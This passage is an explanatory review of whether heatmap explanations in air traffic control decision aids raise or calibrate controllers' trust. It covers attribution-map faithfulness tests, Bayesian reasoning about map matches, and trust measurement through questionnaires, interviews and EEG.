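# Heatmap Explanations in Aviation Decision Aids: Whether They Raise or Calibrate Operators' Trust, and How to Measure It

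## Heatmaps, trust and reliance in aviation decision aids

A decision aid in aviation is software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, such as an air traffic controller, a pilot or a baggage screener. Some aids add a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to explain the recommendation. Developers usually hope that operators will trust advice more when they can see its basis. ARTIMATION, a European project, built and tested such a heatmap for controllers. In an interview about the project, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funds research on air traffic management, called explainable AI a critical step towards better trust. In *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the computer scientist Shahina Begum said the project aimed to make AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable".

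So far, controllers in trials have not reliably reported more trust when a heatmap or similar explanation came with the advice. It matters more for safety whether these displays help controllers trust good advice more than bad advice, but researchers have hardly tested this.

### The controller's task

Air traffic authorities divide controlled airspace into blocks called sectors, and a team of one to three people usually runs each one. *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, lists "ensure separation" first among the duties of the controller at the radar screen. The controller also gives pilots instructions, monitors the radio, scans the display and hands each aircraft over to the next sector.

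Separation means keeping every pair of aircraft a minimum distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives typical minima between airports of 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 miles horizontally in most en-route airspace but permits 3 in some lower airspace. A pair needs to meet only one of the two minima, so one airliner can cross directly above another if 1,000 feet lie between them. *Loss of Separation*, an article in the online safety reference SKYbrary, counts a loss only when a pair breaches both.

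A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will breach the separation minima if nobody acts. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* works through an example. One aircraft, flying at 400 knots, is 100 nautical miles from the point where its path crosses another's, so it will get there in 15 minutes. The second aircraft is 20 miles farther from that point but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute and will be only 5 miles away when the first aircraft crosses. The gap keeps shrinking for a while after that, which takes the pair below the minimum, so the controller has to change the heading, level or speed of at least one of them.

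Finding the conflict is often the harder part. A controller typically looks first for aircraft at the same level, discards the pairs that clearly will not meet, and works out how close the remaining pairs will come. Strong winds can upset the estimate by changing ground speeds, and climbing or descending aircraft need several checks each. Software already helps with this stage. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* describes a system that warns of probable conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Some existing tools can also suggest a turn, but *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024), the report of the ARTIMATION trial, says that controllers' current system flags the conflicting aircraft and leaves the solution to the controller.

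A conflict-resolution advisory supplies that solution. For the pair above, it might read "turn the faster aircraft 15 degrees right", with a line on the radar screen showing the new path. In the MAHALO project, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested such advisories with controllers in Italy and Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, 2022). A controller could accept the advised heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. In the Swedish simulation, the controller could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft.

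This range of responses reflects the fact that most conflicts have several safe solutions, which complicates every later measurement. The MAHALO advisories that a computer had optimised without regard to controllers' habits had a target closest distance between aircraft of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and 10 to 11 in Sweden. Both figures are legal, and a controller who prefers a different margin may change either one without thinking it unsafe. Researchers who measure whether controllers accept "right" advice therefore have to define "right" beforehand.

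Pilots and baggage screeners face a similar choice with other aids. Pilots have onboard equipment that warns of possible collisions, and screeners may have software that marks suspicious objects in X-ray images. The time available and the consequences of a mistake differ considerably between these jobs, so results from one may not apply to another.

### Two displays that share a name

One of the two displays that researchers call a "heatmap" is the attribution map, which colours the parts of the input that most influenced a model's output. If a model reports a knife in an X-ray image, for example, the map might colour the pixels that contributed most to that report. Westin and colleagues mention pixel heatmaps as a common way to explain neural networks. One of their own models read images of the traffic situation, but they showed controllers a diagram of safe headings and a text explanation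 instead of a heatmap.

A trajectory density map colours the flight paths that a conflict-solving algorithm explored before it gave its advice. In the version Hurter and colleagues tested, green marked paths that avoided a conflict and red marked paths that led to one. A controller could see from the map which way each aircraft could turn and how long it could delay the turn before the green area gave way to red.

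An attribution map shows which inputs moved the model's output, while a trajectory density map mostly describes the traffic, by showing which paths the algorithm found to be safe. A controller can compare the density map's green and red areas with the aircraft on the screen. With an attribution map, the controller can only judge whether the coloured inputs are the ones that ought to matter, and a map can highlight those inputs without describing the model accurately. Evidence about one display is therefore weak evidence about the other, even where both papers use the word "heatmap".

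### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research on trust in machines uses definitions from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on work about trust between people. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that another person or a machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, namely what the operator does with the advice.

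Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can change whether a person relies on a machine while their trust in it stays the same. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. In debriefings, controllers in the ARTIMATION trial said they thought they might be more willing to accept the tool's solutions when they were busy. A rise in acceptance during heavy traffic could therefore come from workload alone.

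The review also helps explain why designers expect so much of explanations. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest, which are what the automation does (its performance), how it works (its process) and why its designers built it (its purpose). A heatmap offers information about process. Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation when its algorithms are understandable and seem capable of meeting the operator's goals. Because the algorithms only have to seem capable, a map that looks sensible could raise trust even if the algorithm behind it is poor, while a record of past performance is harder to fake. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to watch two computer agents direct simulated traffic. The controllers found it useful to see the agents' plans, but their trust still depended on how well the agents performed, and it fell as they watched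 one repeat a mistake.

More trust is an improvement only if the aid deserves it. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities *calibration*. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the corresponding failures of behaviour misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In their example of disuse, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the event to be detected is rare. If almost no pairs of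 aircraft are in conflict, even a good detector can produce more false warnings than true ones.

Calibration can look good on average and still be poor where it counts. Suppose that an aid gives 100 advisories, 80 in light traffic and 20 during storms. It is right 90% of the time in light traffic and 60% of the time in storms:

| Conditions | Advisories | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 80 | 72 | 8 |
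| Storms | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 16 |

A controller who expects the aid to be right 84% of the time in all weather is perfectly calibrated overall, but overtrusts the aid by 24 percentage points in storms, which produce half of all the wrong advice. Another controller might expect 85% in light traffic and 80% in storms. Those expectations also average 84%, and they change in the right direction, but far too little. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, meaning that a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. They use *temporal specificity* for the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next, which is low for both controllers.

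Even a controller who expects exactly 90% and 60% cannot tell from those rates which 12 of the storm advisories are right and which 8 are wrong. Accepting all 20 lets through 8 errors, and rejecting them all throws away 12 good solutions. To do better, the controller needs some clue about whether each advisory is right. That clue is the most useful thing a heatmap could provide, and it is much harder to provide than a general feeling of confidence.

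In an experiment outside aviation, people trusted inaccurate aids less but still did not fully correct their bad advice. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, asked 247 people online to check and correct truck routes proposed by simulated aids that were 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% accurate. Participants gave lower trust ratings to less accurate aids, so their trust was at least roughly calibrated, yet their own routes were significantly worse with every imperfect aid than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. The participants were novices, and because the experiment had no condition without an aid, it cannot show that bad advice made people perform worse than they would have alone.

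### Four claims that need different evidence

The idea that an intuitive heatmap earns trust combines four claims. Each could be true while the next is false.

- *The map matches operators' intuition.* To test this, a researcher can ask controllers what they would look at in a given conflict and compare their answers with the map. A good match establishes plausibility. It leaves open whether the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the output.
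- *Operators report more trust.* This takes ratings or interviews from operators who have used the same aid with and without the map. The result describes an attitude, and it says nothing about whether the aid deserved the higher rating.
- *Operators accept more advice.* Here the evidence is a record of what operators did with each advisory. Workload can raise acceptance, and so can conformance, the similarity between the advice and the operator's own plan. All eight controllers whom Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed said they would accept an advisory that matched their own assessment, and seven of them would not need an explanation for it.
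- *Operators accept the right advice more selectively.* Testing this requires some advisories that are wrong, and a separate count of how often operators accept those.

The difference between the last two claims is easy to miss in a summary of results. In the example of 100 advisories, a controller without a map might accept 70 of the 84 right ones and 8 of the 16 wrong ones, 78 in all. With one map, the totals might be 80 right and 14 wrong, or 94 in all. With a different map, they might be 80 right and 4 wrong, or 84 in all. Both maps increase total acceptance, but the one with the higher total is more dangerous because the controller accepts 10 more wrong advisories. A trial in which every advisory was right would not have shown this difference.

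The trials with controllers bear mainly on the middle two claims. Hurter and colleagues found no significant difference in reported trust between a plain advisory, one with a trajectory density map and one with a storyboard of the solution, although with 21 participants they could easily have missed a modest effect. Westin and colleagues found no main effect of transparency on acceptance or on any of their other measures, which did not include a trust rating. Reviewing this work, Fennedy and colleagues conclude that explanations for controllers have not improved outcomes over a baseline without them. There is much less evidence on selective acceptance, because neither the ARTIMATION nor the MAHALO paper describes a condition in which the researchers deliberately gave controllers wrong advice.

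## Checking whether a plausible heatmap reflects the model

When an attribution map highlights the two aircraft that a controller is already worried about, the controller may conclude that the model detected the same conflict. But the match may have nothing to do with the model, because some attribution methods highlight whatever stands out in the input and would do so for almost any model. To find out, an evaluator needs to know how the software makes the map and then test whether the map reflects the model.

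### How software makes an attribution map

The simplest method uses gradients. The software runs the model on the current input and picks one output to explain, such as the score for "turn right". It then calculates the derivative of that score with respect to each input value, which is the rate at which the score would change if that value alone changed slightly. Finally, it takes the size of each derivative, scales the results to a common range and converts them to colours. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this as

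$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where x is the input and S is the model's score. If the model were as simple as S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the derivatives would be 3 and 0.5, and the map would colour x₁ six times as strongly as x₂.

Derivatives describe only the effect of small changes, and once a model is almost certain that there is a conflict, moving one aircraft by 100 metres may not change the score. The map will then put little colour on that aircraft, even if the score would have been low without it. This problem is called saturation. One remedy is *integrated gradients*, which adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one.

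Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on convolutional networks, the type of neural network that researchers have most often used for images. Such a network applies many filters to the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that records where the filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer and combines them in three steps:

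1. Calculate the derivative of the score for the chosen class, $y^c$, with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$.
2. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each feature map. The average is the weight of that feature map for the class:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero (the function called ReLU):

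$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets a total of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the software colours it. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the software sets to zero, leaving the cell blank. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals because those cells probably belong to other classes.

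The resulting grid is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe, and the software stretches it to cover the image. If a radar picture were 140 nautical miles wide, each cell would be 10 miles wide, twice the usual minimum horizontal separation between aircraft, so two conflicting aircraft could easily share one patch of colour.

Perturbation methods need no derivatives. The software hides one part of the input, runs the model again, records how much the score changed, and repeats this for every other part. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps with a small fraction of the computation. It is difficult to choose what should replace the hidden part. Researchers have used blur, a grey patch or the background colour, but any of these can produce an image unlike those the model was trained on.

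### The map for a route adviser

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied the gradient method to a simple route adviser they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which software, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The agent steered one simulated aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles on each side, around a circular no-fly zone with a 5-mile radius. At each step it could turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or keep its heading. A neural network estimated the total future reward for each action, known as its Q-value, and the agent took the action with the highest one.

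The network had six inputs: the aircraft's two position coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the derivative of the highest Q-value with respect to each input and drew the results as bar charts. In the flight they describe, the bars for the zone were highest while the aircraft was passing it, and the bar for the target was highest at the end. They interpret this as a shift in the agent's priorities from safety to reaching its goal.

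That account is plausible, and the paper says such charts enhance trust in the agent's actions, but it reports no test of this on users. No controller rated their trust in the adviser or decided whether to accept its turns.

The paper does not test whether the charts describe the agent correctly either. One reason to doubt that they do is that the zone was always in the same place, so the agent could have learned to avoid it from the aircraft's position alone, without using the zone's coordinates. The derivative for those coordinates estimates what would happen if the zone moved, which never happened in training, so a tall bar is weak evidence that the agent was keeping track of the zone. A better test would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft flies around the new position.

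The other reason is that the highest Q-value measures the agent's expected future reward, which doesn't explain why it chooses one turn over another. Suppose the Q-values for left, straight and right are 50, 48 and 47, and a small change in one input raises all three by 10. That input would get a high bar, although it has no effect on the choice. The derivative of the gap between the two highest Q-values would explain the advice more directly.

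Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a similar interpretation in Amidar, a video game in which the player avoids enemies. The enemies nearest the player seemed the most strongly highlighted, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Across 1,000 frames, however, the researchers found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on the highlighting. They also examined 46 claims that other researchers had based on attribution maps of game-playing agents, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described these maps as primarily an exploratory tool in reinforcement learning.

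### Plausibility and faithfulness

A heatmap is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model. The standard reference for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which took both terms from earlier work. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Experts who approve of a map are therefore judging its plausibility.

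An explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out about language models' explanations of their own answers. In air traffic control, an example would be a heatmap that correctly showed a model basing bad advice on the wrong aircraft. Such a map would be very useful, because a controller could see the mistake.

In a test of plausibility, controllers should name the important aircraft before they see the map, since otherwise it may influence their answers. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, provide three measures of overlap. If G is the set of items that people consider important and S is the set that the map highlights, then:

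- *Intersection over union* is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.
- *Ground truth coverage* is the share of G that the map highlights.
- *Saliency coverage* is the share of S that people named.

If controllers name A and B and the map highlights A, B and C, the three scores are 2/3, 1 and 2/3. Most maps give every aircraft some colour, so the evaluator should decide how much colour counts as a highlight before seeing the results. Boggust and colleagues used a cut-off of one standard deviation above the average for one of their methods.

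These measures are common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods, in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), all such measures have the same weakness, because they compare the map with human knowledge that is independent of the model. A low score could mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map is accurate and the model uses unexpected information.

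A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. In one such test, which Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure, the evaluator deletes the parts of the input that the map marks as most important and checks whether the output changes. Deleting the parts marked as least important should change the output very little.

### An example with six aircraft

Suppose that a model gives the traffic in a sector a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it calls for action. There are six aircraft, A to F, and the score is 0.92, so the aid advises a turn. Controllers who look at the same traffic name A and B as the conflicting pair, and the map highlights A and B. All three overlap scores are 1, so the map is as plausible as it could be. The evaluator then removes aircraft from the simulated traffic and runs the model again:

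| Aircraft removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | |
| A | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| E | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| F | 0.35 | −0.57 |
| A and B | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| C, D, E and F | 0.31 | −0.61 |

Removing A eliminates the conflict between A and B, so a sound model's score should drop sharply, but it barely changes. Removing F, which neither the controllers nor the map picked out, cuts the score by more than half. So although the map is plausible, it does not show what the score depended on.

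Removing one aircraft at a time can hide the model's reliance on A and B. If either were enough to keep the score high, removing just one would change little, even though the model relied on them. Removing both would then cause a large drop, but the second-to-last row shows no such drop. The final row shows that A and B are also not enough to produce the score by themselves.

The test shows that F affects the model's score, but not whether it should. F might be climbing towards the level of the other two aircraft, and the model may have detected something the controllers missed. Or F might be on a route where conflicts were common in the training data, so that the model responds to the route regardless of the current traffic. An engineer could investigate by moving F to a different route or level and seeing how the score changes.

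Evaluators in air traffic control can remove an aircraft from the input and still have a realistic scene, since a sector with five aircraft instead of six is ordinary, whereas a grey patch on a photograph looks artificial. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game in their experiments, instead of painting over pixels, for much the same reason. The evaluator still needs to check how the software represents a missing aircraft. If it fills the empty slot with zeros, the model may treat them as an aircraft at position zero.

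A single case could also be a fluke, so the evaluator should repeat the test on many traffic situations and compare the effect of removing highlighted aircraft with that of removing other aircraft at random. If the aid advises turning a specific aircraft, the evaluator should change that aircraft's level or position rather than remove it, since the advice would make no sense without it.

### Randomising the model's weights

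Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different test in 2018. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, so replacing them with random numbers destroys what it has learned. If a map stays the same after the weights are replaced, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. The researchers randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals.

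Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in an image without a trained model.

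Looking at the maps was a poor way to check whether they reflected the model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map's correlation with the original, taking positive and negative signs into account, had fallen to about zero. The input's shape was especially prominent in the maps when most of the image was blank, as with handwritten digits. Radar pictures also show a few symbols on a plain background, so some methods might colour the aircraft neatly for any model, including an untrained one.

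In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) weakened the case for relying on this test by arguing that a method can fail it because of the images used. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their maps can be similar and both be correct. When they built tasks with several objects, only one of which determined the answer, guided backpropagation did as well on the test as plain gradients. For an aviation aid, this suggests testing on crowded sectors, since a picture with only two aircraft contains little else for a map to highlight.

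Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the opposite problem, that a useless map can pass the randomisation test. Random noise scores extremely well because two patterns of noise look nothing like each other. They also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on this test, did better than plain gradients when they hid parts of the image and measured the change in the output. So two tests that both seem to measure faithfulness can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

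The randomisation test is still worth running because it takes little effort. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For a decision aid, the removal test is more informative because it uses the trained model and traffic that controllers would recognise. Neither test shows whether a method is faithful in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since conclusions about it can vary with the task and the model. A developer therefore cannot rely on another team's result for Grad-CAM and has to test the aid in question. Passing these tests also does not make a map useful. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues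 (2025) found that the method with the best mathematical scores was not the one that helped users most.

### How much trust a matching map should add

A controller with one advisory on the screen cannot run any of these tests, but can see whether the heatmap matches their own view of the traffic. How useful that match is depends on how often it also occurs when the advice is wrong.

Suppose that an aid is right 90% of the time and that its map matches the controller's view in 80% of the cases where it is right. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the advice is right when the map matches:

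$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times m}$$

Here m is the share of wrong advisories for which the map matches. The table compares two maps over 1,000 advisories, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

| | Matches in 60% of wrong cases | Matches in 10% of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Match, advice right | 720 | 720 |
| Match, advice wrong | 60 | 10 |
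| **Probability of being right after a match** | **92.3%** | **98.6%** |
| Mismatch, advice right | 180 | 180 |
| Mismatch, advice wrong | 40 | 90 |
| **Probability of being right after a mismatch** | **81.8%** | **66.7%** |

With the first map, a match should raise the controller's confidence only from 90% to 92.3%. A controller who becomes much more confident than that is overtrusting the aid. With the second map, a match cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 1.4%, which could reasonably affect how closely the controller checks the advice.

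A mismatch is a reason to check the advice, but rarely a reason to reject it outright. Even with the better map, two-thirds of the advisories with a mismatch are right, so a controller who rejected them all would avoid 90 errors but lose 180 good solutions.

A match with the same map raises the probability that the advice is right by more when the aid is less reliable. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, as in the storms of the earlier example, a match with the first map raises that probability to 66.7%, and a match with the second raises it to 92.3%. A match should not change the controller's confidence if the map matches equally often for right and wrong advice, and should lower it if the map matches more often for wrong advice.

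Whether a faithful map matches the controller's view depends partly on the kind of mistake the model makes. If the model responds to the wrong aircraft, a faithful map will show this and the controller will see a mismatch. If it responds to the right pair of aircraft but misjudges how fast one of them is climbing, a faithful map will match the controller's view even though the advice is wrong. Boggust and colleagues found a similar case in an image classifier, which called a snowplough a pickup truck even though the map closely matched the area people had marked.

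Plausibility is therefore a sound cue when tests of that aid, in the conditions where controllers will use it, have shown that the map matches clearly more often when the advice is right. Showing this requires a good number of wrong advisories. With 10, one map would match about 6 times and the other about once. With 100, the margin of error on a 60% match rate is still about 10 percentage points either way, and an aid that is right 90% of the time needs about 1,000 advisories to produce 100 errors.

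A map can meet this condition without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this heatmap, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. An engineer could not use such a map to find a fault, and there would be little reason to expect the pattern to continue in unfamiliar traffic.

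Developers can also make the cue useless by trying to improve it. If they adjust or choose the method until controllers like the maps, they may raise the match rate for wrong advice as well as right advice. If both rates are 95%, a match leaves the probability that the advice is right at 90%, where it started. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* warns that choosing methods for plausibility produces more convincing explanations of wrong decisions, and recommends strengthening the link between plausibility and decision quality instead. For an aviation aid, that means judging a heatmap method by the difference between its match rates for right and wrong advice.

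## Measuring trust with ratings, interviews and brain signals

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Most researchers measure it by asking people to rate it, and a few have also interviewed controllers or recorded their brain activity. These methods can detect a change in trust after a developer adds a heatmap. To find out whether an operator's trust is calibrated, a researcher also has to compare the answers with how reliable the aid was.

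### The 12-item scale

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the best-known trust questionnaire. It was a report for the US Air Force and became a journal article in 2000. Jian and colleagues grouped words that people connect with trust and distrust, and based 12 statements on these groups. An operator rates each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system".

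Researchers usually score the answers by subtracting each distrust rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then averaging all 12. A controller who gives 2 to every distrust statement and 5 to every positive one scores 5.4, while one who gives 4 and 6 scores 5.2. The second controller is both more confident and more wary, which might describe someone who uses the aid but checks it closely. The overall average doesn't show this difference because it treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. The US Army Research Laboratory (2024) re-analysed earlier data with a model that has two factors instead of one. Researchers can report separate averages for trust and distrust alongside the overall score.

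The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, rates the scale 46% against a checklist for developing scales, partly because its creators did not define trust and started with fewer than ten participants per statement. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. This bias does little harm to a comparison of two displays if it raises both scores equally, but it matters more when a researcher wants to know whether trust is too high, because it may have inflated the score.

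One of the statements is "I am familiar with the system". Operators will probably rate this higher with practice, whatever they think of the advice, so researchers should vary the order in which operators use the displays. Twelve statements are also too many to rate after every advisory. The scale works better at the end of a block of traffic, when the operator has seen several advisories from one display.

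There are many alternative trust questionnaires, but Razin and Feigh (2023) analysed questionnaires across the field and describe their validation as highly variable. *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* (2014) noted that no validated scale existed for controllers and aimed to modify the 12-item scale.

### Eurocontrol's questionnaire for controllers

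Eurocontrol, which supports air traffic management across Europe, had already developed the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), a questionnaire for use in simulations. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) describes it. Controllers mark their overall trust on a scale from 0 to 100% before the day's first simulation run and again after the last. At the end of the day they also rate seven possible contributors to trust: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. The two overall marks show whether trust rose or fell, and the seven ratings help to explain why.

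Eurocontrol tried early versions of the questionnaire in two simulations in 2000, with 4 controllers in one and 20 in the other. The controllers could complete it, but the larger group objected to measuring trust in percentages. To them, a controller either trusts a tool and uses it or does not, and "57% trust" meant nothing. In a follow-up questionnaire, 78% agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and 78% agreed that they had varying degrees of confidence in it. Goillau and colleagues concluded that controllers use the word "confidence" for what researchers call trust. Translation can blur the distinction further, because the French word *confiance* may cover both.

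Technical problems had disrupted the second simulation the week before, and trust scores were low. Low scores under those conditions may have little to do with the tool being tested. Controllers also warned that people asked to rate a whole system will rate it at the level of its least trusted part. Each tool therefore needs its own questions, which in a heatmap trial means asking separately about the advice, the map and the simulator.

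By 2003, nobody had tested whether SATI scores predicted what controllers did. Eurocontrol revised the questionnaire in 2007 to make it easier to use and improve its measurement properties. Another limitation of any questionnaire that controllers fill in after a simulation is that no lives were at risk. Goillau and colleagues suspected that controllers might accept a tool in a simulator that they would refuse to rely on with real aircraft, although the psychologist Neville Moray told them he had seen no such difference among military controllers.

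### Single ratings and interviews

The quickest method is to ask one question, such as "How much do you trust this aid?", answered from 0 to 10. It takes a few seconds, so a researcher can repeat it often enough to see trust change. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked for a rating after each of 30 problems and found that asking had little effect on people's decisions. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of disagreements when they gave ratings and 49.9% when they did not. However, they were answering science questions online, and an interruption could be more disruptive for a controller watching live traffic.

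A single trust rating doesn't show why the operator gave it, and the researcher has no other items to check it against. The word "trust" is also a problem for controllers. A researcher could instead ask, "If the aid gave 100 advisories in traffic like this, how many would be right?" The answer is in the same units as the aid's reliability, so the researcher can compare the two to measure calibration. However, the question covers only what the operator believes about the aid's performance, and Lee and See define trust more broadly. The researcher also has to tell controllers what counts as right.

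Interviews are better at uncovering why operators trust or distrust an aid. In Eurocontrol's debriefings, controllers said they could still trust a tool that missed a complicated conflict, such as two aircraft merging, but would lose trust if it missed one simple head-on conflict. Controllers could therefore have very different levels of trust in two aids with the same error rate, and neither a single rating nor an error count would explain why.

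People's answers about quantities are less dependable. When Eurocontrol asked controllers what failure rate was acceptable, some answered "never" and others said one failure a year or one in 100,000 interactions. Moray suggested also asking how many failures they had seen in the past month, to learn whether such answers came from experience or wishful thinking. It makes sense to interview people after they give their ratings, because discussing the aid's faults could change the scores.

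### Questions that resemble trust

Several common questions are easy to mistake for measures of trust, including questions about perceived usefulness. In the second Eurocontrol simulation, some controllers ignored the conflict-detection tool because they thought it was unreliable, and others because it did not help them. A heatmap that made the tool look more reliable would have addressed only the first complaint.

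Willingness to use an aid also depends on more than trust. In the ARTIMATION trial of heatmaps, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness by combining answers to two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and the other about liking its interface. The answers correlated at 0.76, which supports combining them, but neither statement is about whether the advice is right. A controller could like the interface and still want to check everything the tool recommends. Any conclusion that a display raised trust should rest on the questionnaire's separate trust item.

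Agreement applies to a single advisory, so it can differ from trust in the aid as a whole. Controllers who generally distrust the aid may agree with an advisory because they had already chosen the same turn, and those who trust it may disagree with a turn because they prefer a wider margin. Questions about confidence should specify whether they mean confidence in the advisory, the aid or the controller's own skill.

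### Brain signals

Ratings interrupt the task and depend on what people are willing to report. Cartocci and colleagues also used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their headset had eight electrodes, five near the front of the head and three towards the back. They calculated two indices from rhythms called theta and alpha:

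$$\text{Workload} = \frac{\theta_{\text{frontal}}}{\alpha_{\text{parietal}}} \qquad\qquad \text{Approach–withdrawal} = \alpha_{\text{right frontal}} - \alpha_{\text{left frontal}}$$

Here θ and α stand for the strength of the theta and alpha rhythms, and "parietal" refers to the upper back of the head. The frequency of alpha differs between people, so the researchers first recorded each participant for a minute with their eyes closed, when alpha is easiest to see, and found the frequency at which it peaked. They defined alpha as the band within 2 hertz of that peak, and theta as the band from 6 to 2 hertz below it. For someone with a peak at 10 hertz, theta runs from 4 to 8 hertz and alpha from 8 to 12. The researchers then corrected for blinks and checked each second of the recording for signals too large to be brain activity.

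The workload index relies on earlier findings that frontal theta tends to rise with mental effort while parietal alpha falls. If theta drops from 12 to 10 units and alpha rises from 8 to 10, the index (theta divided by alpha) falls from 1.5 to 1.0, which suggests less effort. When a controller starts using a heatmap, such a fall could mean that the controller understands the advice sooner, which would be a benefit, or has stopped checking it, which would be a sign of overtrust. The index could be the same in both cases. Because alpha is strong at rest, a controller whose attention has drifted might also get a low score.

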